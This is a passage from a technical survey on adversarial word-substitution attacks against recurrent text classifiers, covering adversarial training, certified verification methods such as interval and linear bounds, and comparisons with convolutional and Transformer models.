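Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, allowed any small shift of the embeddings. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector s and approximated the worst shift with a single gradient step:

r = ε g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s

The number ε limits the length of the shift over the whole text. The outer update minimises the loss on the original embeddings plus the loss at s + r, with r held constant. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. This method adds one more of each, so it roughly doubles the computation per step.

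A network could make such shifts harmless by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings so that each coordinate had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, weighted by word frequency.

Virtual adversarial training searches for the small shift in the word embeddings that most changes the classifier's output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then trains the network to keep those probabilities stable under that shift. This calculation doesn't use the correct class, so the method can learn from unlabelled texts.

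The main classifier was an LSTM with 1,024 units, first trained as a language model. Miyato and colleagues' IMDB dataset had 25,000 labelled film reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 for testing. The table shows the error on unaltered test reviews.

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Standard, with dropout on the embeddings | 7.39% |
| Random shifts, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
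| Random shifts, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial shifts | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial shifts | 5.91% |
| Both adversarial methods | 6.09% |

Random shifts helped less because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. An average review had 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000 coordinates. To a first approximation, a random shift typically changes the loss only about 1/250 as much as an adversarial shift of the same length.

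Virtual adversarial training did not always help. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review snippets, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the loss on the millions of unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on the fewer than 10,000 labelled ones.

These results measure accuracy on normal text, not robustness. Miyato and colleagues said they did not intend the method as a defence, because a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer. They did not test word substitutions. They also found that adversarial training on labelled reviews eventually overfitted, and the network became less resistant to embedding shifts on test reviews. The information-theoretic bound is meant to limit this gap between training and test risk.

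*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) presents a variant that computes the shift at each position from a set of coefficients, and extends the method to unlabelled texts.

### Why resistance to small shifts may not stop a substitution

Miyato and colleagues found that ε = 5 worked well on the IMDB film reviews. Spread evenly over 239 words, this shifts each word by about 0.32, while two words drawn at random by frequency are typically about √(2 × 256) ≈ 22.6 apart after the rescaling.

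Near-synonyms are closer but still outside this range. After both kinds of adversarial training, the cosine distances between "great" and its 15 nearest neighbours ranged from 0.159 to 0.331. If these embeddings have the typical length of 16, the nearest neighbour is about 9 away, so the shift of 5 would not reach it even if the whole shift fell on a single word.

The output can change sharply when an embedding shifts beyond the tested range. In the three-token network, shifts of up to 1.5 in the last embedding of "a b a" produce no errors for training to correct, but replacing the last token with c, whose embedding is 2.2 away, changes the prediction.

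A larger ball would include the substitutes, but also words with other meanings. In Miyato and colleagues' standard network, the four nearest neighbours of "good" were, in order, "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent". If distance follows the same order, a ball around "good" that contains "excellent" also contains "bad", so training would push the network to treat a good film and a bad one alike. Adversarial training reduced this problem by moving "bad" from third place to 19th.

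It can also make the classifier resist shifts in directions that are of no use to an attacker because no token lies there, and this may reduce accuracy.

### Training on substitutions and mixtures

A more direct approach uses real substitutions in the inner step. Training on the substitution with the highest HotFlip score needs little more computation than an embedding shift, but the score is a first-order estimate, so that substitution may not be the one that raises the loss most.

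Another method, ASCC-Defense, gives each position a weighted average of the embeddings of its permitted tokens, then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the loss. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. ASCC encourages sparse weights, so that a few tokens make up most of the average. At the last position of "a b a", the hull of a and c is the line from 1.0 to −1.2. It includes the harmful substitute, c, but excludes values above 1.0, which a ball around a would cover.

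A classifier that is right at every point of the hull is also right for every combination of permitted substitutions. ASCC does not prove that a classifier is right at every point, because gradient ascent tests only some of them. Training against interval bounds uses limits that hold for every permitted combination.

### A probability for every token

Xu and colleagues wanted an inner search that works for any categorical data and can process a batch of examples at once. Their probabilistic categorical adversarial attack, PCAA, optimises a probability distribution over tokens at every position. It maximises the expected loss minus a penalty for changing too much:

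E[J(x′, y)] − λ · max(0, Σ_i CE_i − ζ)

CE_i is the cross-entropy between the distribution at position i and the original token. It equals −log p_i, where p_i is the probability of keeping that token. The number ζ is the amount of change allowed without a penalty, and λ sets how heavily the attack pays for exceeding it. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a distribution for every position.
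2. Draw several Gumbel-softmax mixtures from these distributions, run the classifier on them and average the gradients.
3. Change the distributions in the direction that raises the objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed number of times.
5. Draw 100 actual sequences from the result. The attack succeeds if one of them stays within the budget and fools the classifier.

When they measured success rates, Xu and colleagues ran this search with several values of ζ.

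The penalty only approximates the number of changes. A position with a 1% chance of keeping its token contributes about one expected change but adds 4.6 to the sum. Since −log p_i is never less than 1 − p_i, the sum is always at least the expected number of changes. Limiting the sum to a given value is therefore stricter than limiting the expected number of changes to the same value.

For N draws and I rounds, the search needs N × I forward and backward passes, however large the vocabulary or the budget. An attack that picks three of the 20 positions in an intrusion record and tries every combination of values at those positions needs about 1.3 billion forward passes.

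Xu and colleagues tested PCAA on two LSTMs, one for the intrusion records described earlier and one for gene sequences with 60 positions and 5 possible values at each. Each table cell gives the success rate and average time. "Combination search" selects the most influential positions and then tries every combination of tokens there. "Greedy" changes the selected positions one by one, and the gradient-guided version uses gradients to select them.

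| Data and budget | Combination search | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, 1 change | 66.1%; 38.5 s | 66.1%; 35.4 s | 41.5%; 2.1 s | 67.6%; 14.0 s |
| Intrusion, 2 changes | 81.2%; 2,028 s | 71.3%; 38.1 s | 63.7%; 2.0 s | 80.5%; 13.8 s |
| Intrusion, 5 changes | over 10 hours | 91.2%; 43.2 s | 82.4%; 4.6 s | 96.6%; 14.6 s |
| Genes, 5 changes | 92.6%; 8.3 s | 83.7%; 0.9 s | 80.5%; 0.04 s | 92.9%; 3.0 s |

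PCAA's advantage is clearest on intrusion records with larger budgets. On gene sequences, where each position has few possible values, trying all combinations is also practical.

PCAA's lead over the combination search in the first row is surprising, because with a budget of one the search tries every possible change and keeps the one with the highest loss. With three classes, the change with the highest loss does not always cause a wrong prediction, which could explain a small difference. In the same row, choosing the position by gradient missed more than a third of the successful single changes.

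### Comparing the defences on one LSTM

Xu and colleagues' training method, PAdvT, uses PCAA for the inner maximisation. For each batch, it optimises one distribution per example in parallel, draws adversarial examples from these distributions and updates the network to lower the average loss on them. It then adjusts λ according to how far the distributions exceeded ζ. If the attack used 10 draws and 20 rounds, the inner search would add about 200 forward and 200 backward passes per example, whereas Miyato and colleagues' method adds one of each.

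The experiment compared five training methods on a bidirectional LSTM for IMDB reviews. All the attacks replaced words with synonyms from fixed lists. The table shows accuracies converted from the reported error rates and averaged over five runs.

| Training | Unaltered | Genetic attack | Combination search | Gradient-guided search | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
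| HotFlip substitutions | 82.6% | 49.4% | 24.8% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| Embedding ball | 67.5% | 43.4% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 21.4% |
| ASCC | 82.2% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| PAdvT | 81.4% | 77.7% | 62.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |

The embedding-ball method builds on the work of Miyato and colleagues but takes repeated gradient steps. It lowered the LSTM's accuracy on unaltered reviews by 17 percentage points, and accuracy against the three strongest attacks was still only about 20%, whereas Miyato and colleagues' networks had become more accurate. The size of the ball, ε, may explain much of the difference, since they tuned it for accuracy on normal text, and a defence needs a larger ball to reach other words.

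ASCC and PAdvT protected the LSTM far better, but lowered its clean accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. PAdvT appears to beat ASCC very slightly against PCAA, but another table in the same paper gives PAdvT 64.5% against PCAA and 74.0% against the genetic attack. By those figures, ASCC was better on every measure. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PAdvT did slightly worse overall, but argue that it is more general because it doesn't assume that similar tokens have similar embeddings.

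They did not test that advantage on a recurrent classifier. They left the intrusion and gene LSTMs out of the defence experiments because each dataset had too few samples, "no more than 1,000", although elsewhere they report 242,467 instances in the intrusion data. The other defence tests used convolutional networks, one on the same IMDB reviews and one that read news articles character by character. On the news articles, PAdvT raised accuracy under the combination search from 16.9% to 49.4%, while HotFlip training raised it to 35.7%. PAdvT also lowered accuracy on unaltered articles from 91.3% to 85.4%.

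It is also unclear how much of the robustness of PAdvT-trained models comes from PAdvT itself. The printed algorithm lists a clean model among its inputs but starts from "a pre-trained robust model". If that model was already robust, the comparison with standard training overstates what PAdvT added.

### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

A developer can adjust the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered reviews and accuracy under attack by changing ζ. When Xu and colleagues raised ζ from 0.1 to 0.4, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6% on unaltered reviews. It rose from 62.5% to 73.7% under the genetic attack, but only from 58.7% to 62.2% under the combination search.

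These values of ζ are surprisingly low if the penalty sums over all the words in a review, as in the formula. The probability that a sampled review contains no change is e^(−ΣCE), so a distribution that stays within ζ = 0.4 would leave at least 67% of its samples unaltered. The program may have averaged over words instead, or the distributions may have exceeded the limit, which the penalty discourages but doesn't prevent.

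Mixing unaltered reviews into the training data raised accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy under the combination search by 0.4. Xu and colleagues also adapted TRADES, a method that trains on unaltered inputs and penalises the difference between the classifier's outputs before and after an attack. On the news classifier, TRADES recovered at most 0.7 points of accuracy and reduced robustness by a similar amount.

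A defense that works against one attack may not work against another. Retraining protected the bank-transaction GRU described earlier against HotFlip, but hardly at all against the language-model attack. Xu and colleagues' four attacks search differently but use the same synonym lists, so the table doesn't show how well ASCC or PAdvT would work against substitutes outside those lists.

The lists of permitted replacements can make training harmful. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, "bad" is a permitted replacement for "good", and in another, replacing "looks" produces "the film expects great". A classifier that learns to give the same answer after every permitted change has to ignore the difference between "good" and "bad" in that first review. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from errors in the lists, and better lists could reduce that loss without weakening the defence against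 real synonyms.

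## Proving that no allowed change alters the prediction

The accuracies under attack in the comparison of defences are all upper limits, because a better search might have found changes that cause errors on more reviews. Even in the three-token network, a search limited to single changes can miss a pair of changes that alters the prediction.

A certificate proves that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's prediction. Testing every allowed sequence could prove this, but Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of 10³¹ allowed versions per film review. Most certification methods therefore calculate a set that is guaranteed to contain every output the attacker can produce, and usually contains others too. If the correct class scores highest in every output in that set, the input is certified.

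Such a method is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input if an allowed change can alter the prediction. It is also incomplete, so when it fails to certify an input, either the input is vulnerable or the calculated set is too large. Most of these methods work from the network's equations and, unlike greedy assessment, need no bound on the submodularity ratio.

### Carrying intervals through the network

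Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. For a weighted sum Σ a_j z_j + b, where each z_j lies between l_j and u_j, the result lies within

Σ |a_j| (u_j − l_j)/2

of the value at the midpoints. Sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, so we can simply apply them to both ends of an interval.

Suppose the attacker may replace any a in "a b a" with b. The embeddings at positions 1 and 3 then lie between 0.2 and 1.0, and the one at position 2 stays at 0.2. The states have these limits:

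- h_1: from tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197 to tanh(1.0) ≈ 0.762
- h_2: from tanh(0.8 × 0.197 + 0.2) ≈ 0.343 to tanh(0.8 × 0.762 + 0.2) ≈ 0.669
- h_3: from tanh(0.8 × 0.343 + 0.2) ≈ 0.442 to tanh(0.8 × 0.669 + 1.0) ≈ 0.911

The last state is always positive, so the two replacements cannot change the prediction, separately or together. Adding the earlier Lipschitz bounds (0.51 and 0.80) would not have proved this, because their sum, 1.31, is more than 0.911.

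The interval for h_3 is exact here because the sequence "b b b" produces its lower end and "a b a" produces its upper end. With one unit and a positive recurrent weight, lowering any embedding lowers every later state, so the lowest values at all three steps occur together in one real sequence.

Intervals also include effects that a gradient misses because of saturation. In the earlier example of a saturated tanh unit, two changes together could lower the pre-activation from 3 to −1. The output interval then runs from −0.762 to 0.995, which includes the large joint effect. A defence that only masks gradients therefore can't produce a false certificate.

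### Why intervals widen in larger networks

When a network has more than one unit, computing a separate interval for each loses the relations between them. Suppose two units both compute tanh(x) from the same embedding x, which lies between 0.2 and 1.0, and a unit at the next step receives the first value minus the second. The difference is always 0. Interval propagation treats the two values as independent, so one can be 0.762 while the other is 0.197, which gives a range from −0.565 to 0.565.

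Recurrence repeats this error at every step. Suppose W rotates a two-unit state by 45 degrees. A rotation never lengthens a change, but all four entries of W have an absolute value of 0.71, so two intervals of equal width produce pre-activation intervals 1.41 times as wide. If the inputs to tanh stay near zero, where it preserves nearly the full width, ten steps can widen the intervals by a factor of about 32. Eventually they cover most of the range from −1 to 1 and are no longer useful.

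### Linear bounds

We can preserve some of the relations by bounding each activation with two straight lines instead of two numbers. Between z = 0.2 and z = 1.0, for example,

0.705z + 0.056 ≤ tanh z ≤ 0.705z + 0.115

The lower line joins the ends of the curve, and the upper line is a tangent with the same slope. The constants are rounded outwards. In the example with two identical units, the terms in x now cancel, so the difference lies between −0.059 and 0.059, about a tenth as wide as the range from intervals.

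A chord and a tangent bound tanh or sigmoid on an interval that lies on one side of zero, because the curve bends in only one direction there. On an interval that crosses zero, the curve bends both ways and the chord may cross it, so the bounding lines must leave more space around the curve.

To bound the correct class's lead over another class, we start at the output and replace each activation with one of its lines. For a lower bound, a positive coefficient takes the lower line and a negative one takes the upper line. Repeating this back to the first step, a procedure called back-substitution, gives

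lead ≥ C + Σ_t q_t · x_t

where C is a constant and q_t is a vector of coefficients for the embedding at step t. If the attacker can shift each embedding by at most ε in some norm, the right-hand side can fall by at most ε Σ_t ‖q_t‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm (for the ordinary Euclidean length, this is the same norm). A positive result certifies the input against that class.

### The products inside an LSTM

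For an LSTM, we also need bounds on the products σ(x) · tanh(y) and σ(x) · y. These are easy to compute with intervals, because the extremes of a product always occur at a corner, where both factors are at an endpoint of their intervals. If a forget gate lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and a cell's content between −1 and 2, the four corner products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result lies between −0.9 and 1.8.

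Linear bounds are harder to find because the function is now a surface over two variables, and we need one plane below it and another above. The surface σ(x) · y is a saddle, which curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so no plane can follow it closely everywhere. Ryou, Chen and colleagues note in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that no formula gives the best planes for either product.

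*POPQORN* (2019) extended linear bounds to recurrent networks and searched for the bounding planes by gradient-based optimisation. In a test on LSTMs that classify questions, it certified how far each word's embedding could move without changing the prediction, and marked the three words with the smallest distances as the most sensitive. However, Ryou and colleagues found that three different verifiers all certified smaller changes at early steps than at late ones, which they attribute to approximation errors that build up over the remaining steps. A small certified distance may therefore result from loose bounds rather than the word's influence on the prediction.

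### Prover

Ryou and colleagues built a verifier, Prover, that replaces most of this search with linear programming. To find a lower plane, it takes the following steps:

1. Calculate the intervals of x and y.
2. Sample 100 points in the rectangle they form.
3. Find the plane that lies below the surface at every sampled point and has the smallest total distance to it.
4. Find the place where the plane rises furthest above the surface, and lower the plane by that amount.

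A plane that fits the samples can still cut the surface between them, so step 4 is needed to make the bound sound. Prover checks every point where the largest violation can occur: the corners, certain points on the edges and, for σ(x) · tanh(y), interior points that solve a fourth-degree equation.

The closest plane for each product doesn't always give the best final proof, so Prover also fits planes to four triangular parts of the rectangle, requiring each plane to be valid over the whole rectangle. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise the certified lead. In a worked example with one LSTM cell, the closest planes proved only that the lead was at least −0.11. The adjusted planes proved that it was at least 0.01, so no allowed change could alter the prediction.

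One comparison used an LSTM that read ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, each in seven slices. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image to analyse changes to the first slice. Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 seconds with adjusted planes, and both versions certified larger changes than POPQORN.

The adjusted planes helped most in deeper networks. Ryou and colleagues let every pixel change by 0.01 and tested 100 correctly classified images, each read in four slices. For a network with one LSTM layer, Prover certified 89% of the images with single planes and 91% with adjusted ones. With three layers, the rates were 65% and 95%. Longer sequences were harder to certify. For a one-layer network that read seven slices, the rates were 56% and 63%.

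Prover was also the first verifier to certify realistic LSTM speech classifiers. On a dataset of 35 spoken words, it certified 75% of correctly classified recordings against noise 110 decibels quieter than the signal, and 46% against noise 100 decibels quieter. The classifier's accuracy was 80%, so about 37% of all recordings would be both correctly classified and certified at the louder noise level.

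### Do LSTM products need special planes?

A comparison on film-review sentences in *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) suggests that specially designed planes are not always necessary. The test shifted only the first word's embedding, by up to 0.04 in each coordinate. AutoLiRPA, a general tool that bounds sigmoid, tanh and multiplication separately, certified 93% of the sentences in 37 seconds. POPQORN also certified 93%, but took 1,517 seconds. LinSyn, which fits planes to any activation function and checks them with a solver, certified 90% to 91% in 1,074 seconds.

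Paulsen and Wang explain that the two inputs of an LSTM product are separate variables, so bounding each part on its own loses little precision. The same tool did much worse when they replaced the sigmoid gates with a different S-shaped function, certifying 16% compared with LinSyn's 82%. The experiment also changed only one word, so it gives little evidence about inputs in which every step can change.

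### Planes that tilt less

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, fit both planes together. The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a block, and their verifier, DeepPrism, minimises

α · (height at the centre) + (1 − α) · (sum of the corners' deviations from the centre)

The height at the centre determines the block's volume. The second term is a proxy for surface area and penalises steep planes. They chose α = 0.674 after searching over a range of values.

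Minimising the volume between the upper and lower planes gives the same planes whether they are fitted together or independently, because the volume is a fixed area times the difference between their heights at the centre, and no constraint links the two planes. With enough sample points, Prover's distance measure leads to the same planes. The improvement must therefore come from the penalty on tilt or from less sampling error, although they argue that earlier methods lost accuracy by fitting the planes independently.

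The table compares DeepPrism with Prover and RNN-Guard, a certified defence from 2023, using one plane on each side. Each cell gives the share of tested samples certified and the reported running time in seconds.

| Data and allowed change | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 4 slices, 1 layer, 0.012 | 40%; 5.8 | 45%; 1.5 | 83%; 1.8 |
| Images, 4 slices, 3 layers, 0.012 | 20%; 17.7 | 25%; 4.6 | 59%; 5.3 |
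| Images, 7 slices, 1 layer, 0.012 | 7%; 10.9 | 14%; 2.7 | 53%; 3.0 |
| Spoken digits, −80 dB | 0% | 70%; 21.8 | 72%; 21.0 |
| Film reviews, 0.05 | 51%; 57.1 | 77%; 22.2 | 84%; 22.8 |
| Film reviews, 0.09 | 27%; 59.3 | 27%; 25.3 | 28%; 24.9 |

DeepPrism's advantage is large on images but small on speech, and on film reviews it almost disappears for larger changes.

When the verifiers could combine several planes, the way they divided the rectangle mattered more than the choice between Prover's objective and DeepPrism's, which made little difference. On film reviews with a change of 0.07, DeepPrism certified 59% with single planes, 71% with planes for four triangles and 88% with planes for sixteen small rectangles. The running time rose from 23 to 99 and then 233 seconds.

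### Splitting intervals that cross zero

Dividing the problem into cases can also tighten the bounds. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) start with POPQORN's bounds. If these don't certify the input, the method selects a unit whose pre-activation interval crosses zero and treats its negative and positive values separately. It certifies the input only if the proof succeeds in both cases.

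For ReLU, each case is exactly linear, so the split removes all of that unit's approximation error. For tanh, the curve in each case bends only one way, so the bounding lines can fit it more closely, but a gap remains. A split at an early step also tightens the bounds at every later step.

Lin and Hong give an illustrative example in which the correct class scores at least 0.18 but a rival could score as high as 0.21. After one split into a positive and a negative case, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in the positive case, and at least 0.27 and at most 0.17 in the negative case. The correct class wins in both cases, which proves the input safe.

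Each split can double the number of cases, so the method splits only the five units with the highest SHAP values, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the correct class's score. It splits them in order of time step, with a limit of 31 refinements.

The experiments used simple recurrent networks on CIFAR-10 images, which the networks read in slices, and on pen strokes. For each of 50 samples, Lin and Hong increased the allowed change in steps of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then tested whether splitting could certify the sample at that size. The table shows how many samples splitting certified. The original bounds failed on all 50 samples in every cell but the first, where they failed on 43.

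| Data and sequence length | 16 units, ReLU | 16 units, tanh | 64 units, ReLU | 64 units, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 steps | 24 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| Images, 32 steps | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Strokes, 30 steps | 20 | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Strokes, 45 steps | 5 | 16 | 3 | 6 |

Lin and Hong conclude that splitting tends to help tanh more in narrow networks and ReLU more in wide ones, except on the longest strokes. The tanh networks always took longer to verify, because each case needs new bounding lines. The counts don't show which activation is easier to certify overall, since the original bounds may fail at a different size of change for each sample. A recovery may also extend the certified change by as little as 0.001.

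The method also worked on small LSTMs. For these, Lin and Hong split at the point, not necessarily zero, that leaves the least area between the lines. When an 8-unit network read images in two steps, the method recovered 38 of 49 samples. With seven steps, it recovered at most 15 of 50 at any network size.

### Enclosing a set of tokens

All the certified rates so far concern continuous changes to images, recordings, pen strokes or word embeddings. Lin and colleagues shifted every coordinate of a word's embedding by up to a fixed amount, and argue that this makes sense for text because similar words have nearby embeddings. But a certificate for shifts of up to 0.05 covers replacing one word with another only if their embeddings differ by at most 0.05 in every coordinate.

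For tokens, the attacker instead has a finite set of candidates at each position. Jia and colleagues enclose their embeddings in the smallest box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes:

l_j = min over candidates v of (e_v)_j, and u_j = max over candidates v of (e_v)_j

Interval propagation can start from this box, but most points in it match no token. If two candidates have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), while their convex hull contains only the line segment between them. The network may misclassify a point such as (1, 0) that no attacker can produce, and the proof will then fail even if no allowed change alters the prediction.

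Linear bounds can avoid part of this problem. Their final formula is linear in each embedding, so its lowest value over the hull always occurs at a real candidate. We can simply calculate q_t · e_v for each candidate and keep the smallest:

lead ≥ C + Σ_t min over v of q_t · e_v

If the attacker may change at most K tokens, we start from the value for the original tokens and subtract only the K largest drops. The activation lines must still be valid for every allowed sequence, so errors can remain in the earlier stages.

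A simpler idea is to give all interchangeable words the same embedding, so that no substitution changes the prediction. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Training with certified bounds

Jia and colleagues trained networks to produce tight interval bounds. For each example, they calculated an upper limit on the loss over all permitted substitutions and minimised

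(1 − κ) J + κ J_max

where J is the normal loss, J_max is the upper limit and κ sets the balance between them. They began with each box shrunk to the original embedding and gradually expanded it to full size. Training took two to four times as long per pass through the data as normal training.

They also trained a layer that transforms each word's embedding before computing the box, so that the candidate words fit into a smaller one. Without this layer, a convolutional classifier reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

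Each word had up to eight allowed replacements, and the attacker could change every word at once. The table shows results for a bidirectional LSTM on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Four randomly altered copies of each review | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true accuracy against all permitted substitutions lies between the two columns. The columns differ by only 1.7 percentage points for the LSTM trained with interval bounds. For the LSTM trained on altered copies, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 33.0%, because its interval bounds are too loose to narrow the range.

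Certified training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 89% to 81% in the convolutional version. However, checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

The guarantee covers only words on the permitted lists. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work.

### Insertions, deletions and budgets

A deletion moves every later token to a different step, so a separate interval for each position isn't enough. Intervals can cover such edits if we calculate one for each combination of the number of tokens processed and the number of edits used. Lin and Hong list *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* among the certifiers that use interval-style bounds.

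For "a b a" with at most one deletion, the calculation runs as follows:

1. After the first a, the state is 0.762 if the attacker kept it and 0 if the attacker deleted it.
2. After b, the state is 0.669 with no deletion. With one deletion, it is 0.762 if b is missing or 0.197 if the first a is missing, so the interval runs from 0.197 to 0.762.
3. After the final a, the state is 0.911 with no deletion. With one deletion, reading a takes the previous interval to a range from 0.820 to 0.923, and deleting a leaves the state at 0.669. The combined interval runs from 0.669 to 0.923.

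Every possible state is positive, so no single deletion changes the prediction. For a sequence of T tokens and a budget of K deletions, this method needs about T × K intervals, while the number of edited sequences grows much faster. The same method can also handle a limit on substitutions. Combining different histories into one interval adds states that no sequence produces, so the bounds may become too loose to prove that the prediction stays the same.

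### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many random versions of the input and returns the class with the most votes. It doesn't need bounds on activation functions. For tokens, one simple way to randomise the input is to keep k randomly chosen positions out of T and mask the rest.

If an attacker substitutes K tokens, a vote can change only when the random selection includes at least one of them. The probability of this is

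Δ = 1 − C(T − K, k) / C(T, k)

With two classes, the prediction is safe if the probability that a vote goes to the winning class exceeds 1/2 + Δ. For a 100-word text with 10 words kept and 3 substituted, Δ is about 0.27, so this probability must exceed about 0.77.

We can only estimate a class's true probability by running the classifier repeatedly. If the class wins 850 of 1,000 votes, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts its true probability above 0.79 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies the text with the same confidence.

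This proof works for a sigmoid, tanh or ReLU network of any size, and for any replacement words, because it uses only the votes. But it applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network. The voting classifier must predict from a tenth of the words, which can reduce its accuracy. Keeping more words helps accuracy but raises Δ. With 30 words kept, Δ is about 0.66, and even a unanimous vote could not certify the text against three substitutions.

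## Recurrent models compared with convolutional and attention models

Voting over masked inputs can certify the robustness of any classifier, but only recurrent networks have long chains of states and gates that erase memory. If recurrence itself makes a classifier fragile, a convolutional network or a Transformer trained on the same data to a similar accuracy should withstand more attacks.

### Convolution and recurrence

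Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, trained a convolutional classifier and a bidirectional LSTM on the same pretrained word embeddings. They attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset with three synonym-based methods. On IMDB film reviews, the two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered text (89.7% and 89.1%), and every attack reduced both below 3%. On Yahoo! Answers questions, the LSTM was slightly more accurate under attack, at 6.5% to 12.2% compared with 4.9% to 7.2% for the convolutional network.

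The networks differed more when they had been trained to resist attacks. The table shows accuracy on IMDB reviews. The attack, PWWS, takes its synonyms from the WordNet database.

| Training | Convolutional, unaltered | Convolutional, attacked | LSTM, unaltered | LSTM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.7% | 0.6% | 89.1% | 0.2% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 67.5% |
| Fast gradient attack | 85.0% | 63.6% | 85.1% | 72.2% |
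| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 76.8% |

Interval training worked better for the convolutional network than for the LSTM, which is consistent with intervals widening at every step of a recurrent network. Training against the fast gradient attack of Wang, Yang and colleagues worked better for the LSTM by a similar margin.

Bouri and Saoud's method, growth-bound training, calculates an upper limit M_ij on how fast output i can change with input j, and adds the sum of these limits to the training loss. For an LSTM, the limits cover one update of the cell. Bouri and Saoud describe an accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB as certified, but their results list the same figure as accuracy under a particle swarm attack (a search using a population of altered texts), so a stronger attack could lower it.

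Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits T_ijk on the second derivatives of LSTMs and convolutional networks. They prove that if the input changes by δ, output i changes by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

M_ij holds over the whole input range, so the first sum is already a valid limit and the second sum can only loosen it. Penalising curvature may still improve training, but this formula can't provide the tighter certificates that the paper claims.

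Other comparisons also give little reason to blame recurrence. *BAE* (2020) presents an attack that masks a word and uses the language model BERT to propose replacements. On three classification tasks, it left an LSTM with accuracies of 45.7%, 50.2% and 32.4%, and a convolutional network with 44.4%, 51.0% and 29.6%. In a reading-comprehension test, *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that LSTMs did much better than convolutional models under every attack. Texts optimised against one type also worked against the other, which suggests that the two share many weaknesses. (The convolutional results of Lei and colleagues can't help here, because their network's scores varied from run to run.)

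### Self-attention and recurrence

In each layer of a Transformer, self-attention gives every position a weighted average of vectors from all positions, with weights that depend on how well pairs of tokens match. A Transformer passes no hidden state from one token to the next. LSTM classifiers are usually compared with BERT, a Transformer pretrained on a large body of text. BERT generally withstands attacks better, but *BAE* suggests that BERT's size and pretraining may be the reason.

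In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these causes by comparing a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and a three-layer version of BERT without pretraining. The models' accuracies on Yelp reviews were 90.7%, 93.7% and 87.3%, respectively. Each attack could change one word in each of 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

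| How the attack chose the change | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, tried at each word | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Word with the lowest attention weight | 16% | 11% | 32% |
| Word with the highest attention weight | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Word whose masking matters most | 79% | 52% | 53% |

The small BERT is the fairest comparison with the LSTM, since it had no pretraining and was less accurate on unaltered reviews. The masking attack still succeeded 26 percentage points less often against it than against the LSTM. Pretraining and extra size made almost no difference to that result, although they may explain why BERT resisted synonym attacks better. Hsieh and colleagues say that the attention models were consistently harder to attack, but changing the word with the lowest attention weight worked twice as often on the small BERT as on the LSTM.

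The LSTM also had an attention layer, and in one example a single word received 53% of the attention weight. Some of the LSTM's fragility may therefore come from this layer, and an LSTM that predicts from its last state might behave differently.

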